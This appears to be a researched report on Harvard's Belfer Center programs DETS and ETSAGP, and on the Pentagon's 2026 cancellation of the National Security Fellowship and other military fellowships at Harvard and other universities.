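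The other initiative is IB3, short for Bioconvergence, Biosecurity, and Bioresilience. "Bioconvergence" is the Center's word for the merging of biology with AI, engineering and digital systems. McQuade initially led IB3 with Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser. They held closed meetings with senior people from government, industry and universities to work out policy. Sherwood-Randall then led a report that proposes "deterrence by resilience" as a U.S. strategy. The name suggests a familiar argument from defense policy, that an enemy has less reason to attack a country that can withstand the attack.

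### How the two programs compare

| | DETS | ETSAGP |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Defense policy, technology in security, and carrying out strategy | Technology in diplomacy, governance and competition between states |
| Leadership | Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff | McQuade, a former research executive, with O'Sullivan |
| Main fellows | Military and intelligence officers | Doctoral students and recent PhDs, with company technologists from 2026 |
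| Main audience | Officers, defense officials and Kennedy School students | Policymakers, scientists, technology companies and students |

ETSAGP and DETS have different staff, and O'Sullivan's role in ETSAGP also gives it a different standing. The Center's call for fellows names her and McQuade as the program's leaders, while no source describes her as having a similar role in DETS.

The senior fellows follow the same division. In 2025 DETS had three, all of whom had worked for or advised the Pentagon: Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense; Aditi Kumar, the former second-in-command of the Defense Innovation Unit; and Thomas Kenney, chief executive of the company Tycho.AI and a former member of the Defense Science Board. Sherwood-Randall, ETSAGP's senior fellow that year, had most recently worked in government on homeland security and energy.

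The ETSAGP and DETS fellowships also depend on different institutions. ETSAGP selects and pays its scholars. The main DETS fellowship, which had 19 members in the class of 2023, relies on the armed forces and intelligence agencies to send people. DETS was therefore much more exposed when the Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop sending officers to Harvard.

The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy* lists ETSAGP's three research initiatives as AI and statecraft, biotechnology and health, and space policy. All three overlap with fields that DETS covers.

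The programs usually study different uses of AI. A 2025 DETS publication examines the technology and law of the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of autonomous weapons, and how those weapons might help defend Taiwan. Move37 is about AI in negotiations. But the programs' subjects often overlap. In February 2024, DETS held its session on regulating private AI companies, a subject that would now fit at least as well in ETSAGP. One of ETSAGP's first fellows, Anatoly Levshin, worked on AI in decisions about diplomacy and security. A later fellow, Josh Entsminger, studies the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, according to the Belfer Center's *Josh Entsminger*.

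Some duplication is normal in a center of small projects, and it may be useful, since a student interested in AI can hear from both officers and engineers. Still, it is odd that the Center's account of 2025 describes ETSAGP working with the environment program on data centers but mentions no joint work between ETSAGP and DETS.

### Money, and whether the Center was restructured

Gifts from the Belfer family paid for part of the growth. The Center used them, through the New Initiatives Fund and the Innovations in National Security Fund, to strengthen existing programs, start new research and recruit senior people. Laurence Belfer became co-chair of the Center's International Council in 2025.

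No source gives DETS's budget or links the program to the second fund, though that fund seems a natural way to finance it. The Center's 2023 report names three foundations that supported Russia Matters, its website on US-Russian relations, but no funder for DETS. In her 2024 letter, O'Sullivan listed finding new sources of funding among the challenges for the Center as a whole.

O'Sullivan set new priorities, added programs and grouped some projects together. At least one older project, TAPP, closed, but this happened in the summer she arrived, so her agenda may have had nothing to do with it. "Restructuring" is too strong a word for these changes, and no source describes a single plan to reorganize the Center. O'Sullivan's 2024 letter said the Center had gone through a "thoughtful transformation," but the examples she gave were a new website and a new format for the annual report.

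O'Sullivan's later letters also give no indication that the Center was shrinking. In *Welcoming the Belfer Center Community Back to Campus, Fall 2025*, O'Sullivan (2025) acknowledged that Harvard faced pressure from the US government but referred to the Center's "growing staff." In the *2025 Director's Letter* (Belfer Center, 2025), she counted 196 fellows and visiting scholars, which she called one of the Center's largest groups ever. Her claim is hard to check against the larger total for 2022 because that total included master's students. The Center reported more than 150 research fellows that year.

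## The end of Pentagon-sponsored fellowships at Harvard, and the program in 2026

The National Security Fellowship, the main DETS fellowship, is almost forty years older than the program. Graham Allison, then dean of the Kennedy School, and the historian Ernest May founded it in 1984 as one of the school's first executive education programs, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard leaders salute National Security Fellows*. It was part of the Defense Project before DETS took it over in 2023.

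The armed services and intelligence agencies choose candidates for the fellowship internally and nominate them, according to the Belfer Center's *National Security Fellowship*. Nobody can apply directly. Most fellows are lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval commanders, and the rest are civilian officials of similar seniority. The Belfer Center's 2021 annual report also mentions officers from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

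More than 800 people have completed the program since 1984, an average of about 19 a year. It had 17 fellows in 2020–21, 19 in the class of 2023 and only a dozen in the most recent class, 2025–26.

Fellows spend ten months taking classes across Harvard, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Tufts University's Fletcher School. They run a seminar series, "For the Common Defense," that introduces the rest of the Kennedy School to national security. They also help with DETS events and publications and join working groups elsewhere in the Center. One class met on Tuesday mornings with retired General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to learn how senior military leaders think. The Belfer Center reported that the class's research ranged from corruption in multiethnic societies to AI and space.

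The fellowship's status as a senior service college program mattered a great deal to officers because it made the fellowship count as a year at a war college, where the services prepare people for the most senior jobs. The Associated Press article *Pentagon’s Break With Ivy League Leaves Colleges Bracing for Further Changes* describes such fellowships as a pipeline to the top ranks. Its examples include General James McConville, a former Harvard fellow who led the Army from 2019 to 2023. These careers are weak evidence that Harvard made anyone a better general, because the services nominate people who already look likely to rise.

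### The two orders of February 2026

On February 6, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, would stop sending officers to Harvard. His memo, *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (Department of War, 2026), ended all graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard for active-duty service members, starting in the 2026–27 school year. Those already enrolled could finish.

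Hegseth also told the services to review their graduate programs at the other Ivy League universities, and at any university that he considered similarly hostile to critical thinking and close to foreign adversaries. Three weeks later, on February 27, he extended the cuts. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists 93 canceled fellowships at 22 institutions, and the individual entries do add up to that total:

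| Institution | Fellowships canceled |
|---|---|
| Harvard University | 21 |
| Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies | 11 |
| Saint Louis University | 8 |
| MIT | 7 |
| Georgetown University | 6 |
| Tufts University | 6 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 5 |
| Eight other universities | 14 |
| Seven think tanks | 15 |
| Total | 93 |

Harvard lost the most places, 21. The National Security Fellowship had a dozen, so other parts of the university probably hosted the rest.

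The second memo covers all of the department's personnel, including civilians, while the first covered only active-duty service members. It also names 21 possible replacements. Fifteen are civilian universities, among them Liberty University, Hillsdale College, the University of Michigan and the University of North Carolina. The others are three colleges with a military tradition, including Virginia Tech, and three government centers.

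The orders did not affect most military education. The American Council on Education (ACE), which represents colleges, reviewed internal Pentagon guidance from February. Its *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) reports that the policy did not apply to officer training for undergraduates, tuition assistance for off-duty study, or some professional degrees in medicine, dentistry and law.

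It was less clear whether service members could still attend Harvard at their own expense. According to *Why the Pentagon Is Cutting Off Harvard and What That Means* (2026), they could, because Hegseth had ended only the funding, the paid assignments and the military education credit. But Jeremy Weinstein, the Kennedy School's dean, wrote that the policy "discontinues graduate school enrollment at Harvard for active-duty service members," in a letter quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School Offers Contingency Plans for U.S. Military Applicants*.

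When a reporter asked the Pentagon for more detail in March, a spokesperson had "nothing to add," according to WBUR's *Harvard Kennedy School offers contingency plans to military students*. At least one officer retired from the military over the uncertainty. Gannon Hendrick, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve who works for the president of the Iowa Senate, retired before he enrolled at the Kennedy School that fall. He feared that, halfway through the year, the Army would accuse him of breaking the order, he told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs*, 2026).

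### The Kennedy School's offer to military applicants

Weinstein sent the letter in the first week of March, shortly before admission decisions. It let active-duty applicants defer for up to four years if they could not enroll right away. The school normally allows a deferral of one year, and only in a few cases. Someone admitted for fall 2026 could wait until fall 2030 to enroll, after President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

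The school also arranged for policy schools at Tufts, the University of Chicago, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Michigan to give quick decisions to applicants who could not attend Harvard. The cuts outside Harvard were narrow. Tufts, for example, had just lost six senior fellowships, but its dean still expected to enroll service members in degree programs that fall. Michigan was on Hegseth's list of possible new partners.

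These measures helped degree applicants, a larger group than the fellows. About 8 percent of the Kennedy School's degree students had a military affiliation that year. The measures did not help the National Security Fellowship, which depends on nominations from the armed services.

### Hegseth's reasons and the case against the cuts

Hegseth objected mainly to what officers learned. He wrote that universities too often taught them "what to think not how to think," and that Harvard's faculty were biased against military action and discouraged other views. In the Department of War's *War Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University*, he complained of officers who came back with "heads full of globalist and radical ideologies."

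Hegseth, who has a master's degree from the Kennedy School, also accused Harvard of research partnerships with the Chinese Communist Party, of allowing attacks on Jews and of discriminating by race. He doubted that expensive private universities were good value compared with public universities and the military's own graduate schools. He ended his video with "We train warriors, not wokesters. Harvard, good riddance," according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Military to Sever Some Academic Ties with Harvard, Hegseth Says*.

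The timing gives some reason to doubt that education was the only motive. Talks between the administration and Harvard over a wider settlement had collapsed on February 3 after Trump changed his demands, according to Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University* (2026). Trump had also said that week he would seek $1 billion in damages from the university.

Harvard had issued no statement when its alumni magazine covered the announcement, so former officers and outside groups made most of the public case for the fellowships. Craig Wonson, a retired Marine colonel, had been a fellow at Yale and later taught at the Naval War College for eight years. In Army Times' *Why military fellowships at civilian universities matter* (2026), he argues that officers chosen for these programs have already spent decades learning tactics and operations. At that stage, he needed a wider view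 of strategy. He also draws on his own experience to reject the charge of indoctrination. He adds that students came to him to ask how civilian casualties happen, or how commanders balance protecting civilians against completing the mission and keeping their own troops safe.

In *The Hegseth Doctrine*, Branch and Cameron (2026) make a similar argument about the war colleges. Both are Kennedy School graduates, and Cameron is a retired Air Force major. They point out that war college students are mostly senior officers, and that the 2018 National Defense Strategy described professional military education as stagnant. They quote Rosenbach as saying that officers "need exposure to nontraditional military perspectives and thoughts."

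Most of Hegseth's proposed replacements were civilian universities rather than war colleges, which weakens this argument because officers would meet people from outside the military there too. The more specific loss is Harvard's mix of students. O'Sullivan has said that more than half of Kennedy School students come from other countries and that many never expected to befriend an American officer. Some of them will go on to run governments, and Branch and Cameron argue that knowing them could help an officer in a crisis. That is plausible, though they give no example.

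Critics also warned that the military would lose touch with research on new technology. Carrie Lee, who used to teach at a senior service college, said in NOTUS's *Hegseth’s Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members* that the Pentagon was cutting itself off from "a major engine of research" while trying to adopt AI. Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, noted that the Army's AI center is at Carnegie Mellon, one of the universities on the list. Branch and Cameron cite the Pentagon's large contracts with MIT and Johns Hopkins. But the two memos canceled places for officers, not research contracts, so the contracts are better evidence of the universities' value to the military than of what it would lose from the cuts.

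Foreign influence is a more serious concern, and Branch and Cameron acknowledge it. They cite a 2025 congressional investigation that faulted six universities for using American public money to fund doctoral programs for Chinese students, some with ties to China's military. Harvard was not among the six, and only one of them, Carnegie Mellon, lost fellowships in February. Hegseth may have had other evidence, but ACE found that the Pentagon had released no analysis behind its choices.

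The criteria for the new partners also include both "intellectual freedom" and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department." These are hard to reconcile, since a university that protects intellectual freedom will have some trouble guaranteeing that few people there criticize the Department publicly. Lindsey Tepe of ACE called it an "incredible overreach" for the Pentagon to take a position on where service members should study, and ACE warned in its brief of a precedent for politicizing military education.

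Some people with military backgrounds agreed with Hegseth. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’* quotes an active-duty Princeton graduate, who had not held one of the fellowships, as saying he "kind of applauds" the decision because the university was "not military-friendly at all." His account and Wonson's are both personal impressions. Supporting Hegseth's claim about return on investment would require comparing how officers performed after Harvard or Yale with how they performed after a war college, and neither side has offered that comparison.

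### The "hiatus"

In April, Harvard held a reception for the dozen officers in what was, for now, the last class. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, called the fellowship "a crown jewel" and spoke of the university's long connection with the military. Allison pointed out that Harvard has 18 recipients of the Medal of Honor, more than any institution apart from the service academies. Hegseth had cited nearly the same fact in February as an example of what Harvard used to be.

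Several speakers, including Rosenbach, who directs the fellowship, called the moment bittersweet and described the change as a hiatus rather than the end of the program. Judging from the orders, this appears to have been a hope. The February 27 memo applies to the 2026–27 academic year "and beyond" and gives no conditions under which Harvard could return.

By the summer the Pentagon was replacing the Harvard fellowship with a similar one at other civilian universities. Swai (2026), in *Hegseth turns to University of North Carolina, Virginia Tech*, reported for The Hill in July that those two universities would be the first to host the revised fellowship, with others to follow. Like Harvard's, it lasts ten months and takes the place of attending a war college.

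Duke Law's entry on the dispute in a database of campus speech cases listed no litigation as of April. In October, The Harvard Crimson still treated the policy as in force. No source reports a lawsuit over the fellowships, a settlement or a reversal since then.

The Kennedy School already had another way to bring in people with military experience. Its American Service Fellowship, which it announced in July 2025, before the Pentagon's break, offers 50 full scholarships worth $100,000 each to mid-career public servants. The school expected about half to come from military service. The first class, which arrived in fall 2026, includes a retired Navy medical planner and a man who spent more than 20 years in the Army, including as a Special Forces officer. Students can still learn from people like these, but a scholarship for people who have left the military cannot replace the connection to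 active service that the National Security Fellows provided, since those fellows were returning to it, often in bigger jobs.

### DETS in 2026

Rosenbach still directed DETS in 2026. The Belfer Center's *2026 Spring Gathering* (2026), the program for two days of events in April, lists him as its director, as does a Belfer Center biography that was online in June. The biography is partly out of date, since it also lists him as serving on two government advisory boards, and his Harvard Kennedy School page described both positions in the past tense by April.

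The same page lists him as teaching in Senior Executives in National and International Security, a short course that draws senior military leaders. Hegseth's ban on certificate programs probably bars active-duty officers from taking it, though no source confirms this.

The spring events included a dinner in honor of Ash Carter, at which Rosenbach was due to speak. The dinner celebrated a new visiting professorship in Carter's name, funded by more than 65 donors. The first holder is Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who works in the Center's other technology program, ETSAGP. There was also a live crisis exercise, which the New York Times reporter David Sanger was due to moderate. Colonel Jay Ireland, an Army armor officer and National Security Fellow, was on the panel.

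Less is known about the rest of the DETS team. Alexa Kalach, a Kennedy School master's student who studies what new technologies mean for defense policy, was a research assistant in September, according to the Belfer Center's *Alexa Kalach*. She had held a policy fellowship at the Pentagon in 2026, so at least one Harvard student worked there despite Hegseth's break with the university.

In September the Belfer Center (2026) introduced three new faculty members and four new senior fellows, none of whom it placed with DETS. The newcomers included Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards. It is unclear whether the program's senior fellows from 2025, such as former deputy defense secretary Kathleen Hicks, stayed for another year.

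No source lists a DETS publication from 2026. In March, the first highlight on the program's Belfer Center page was still a visit from February 2024. The outdated page is weak evidence that the program has stopped working, and the Center's home page still featured DETS among its programs in June. The program's two large studies of 2025 relied on research fellows, students and recent graduates, so it could continue such work without the officers. Its events are more likely to suffer, because the officers ran many of them and made up a large part of the audience.

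The Center is recruiting other fellows for 2027–28. The Belfer Center's *Fellowships* gives an application deadline of December 1, 2026. The open programs include one for American and foreign intelligence officers, which is separate from DETS. The deadline is largely irrelevant to the National Security Fellowship, which takes only nominees and whose page still lists dates for 2024–25. The sources don't show whether the Center plans to offer the National Security Fellowship in 2027–28, but the armed services cannot send anyone while Hegseth's orders stand.
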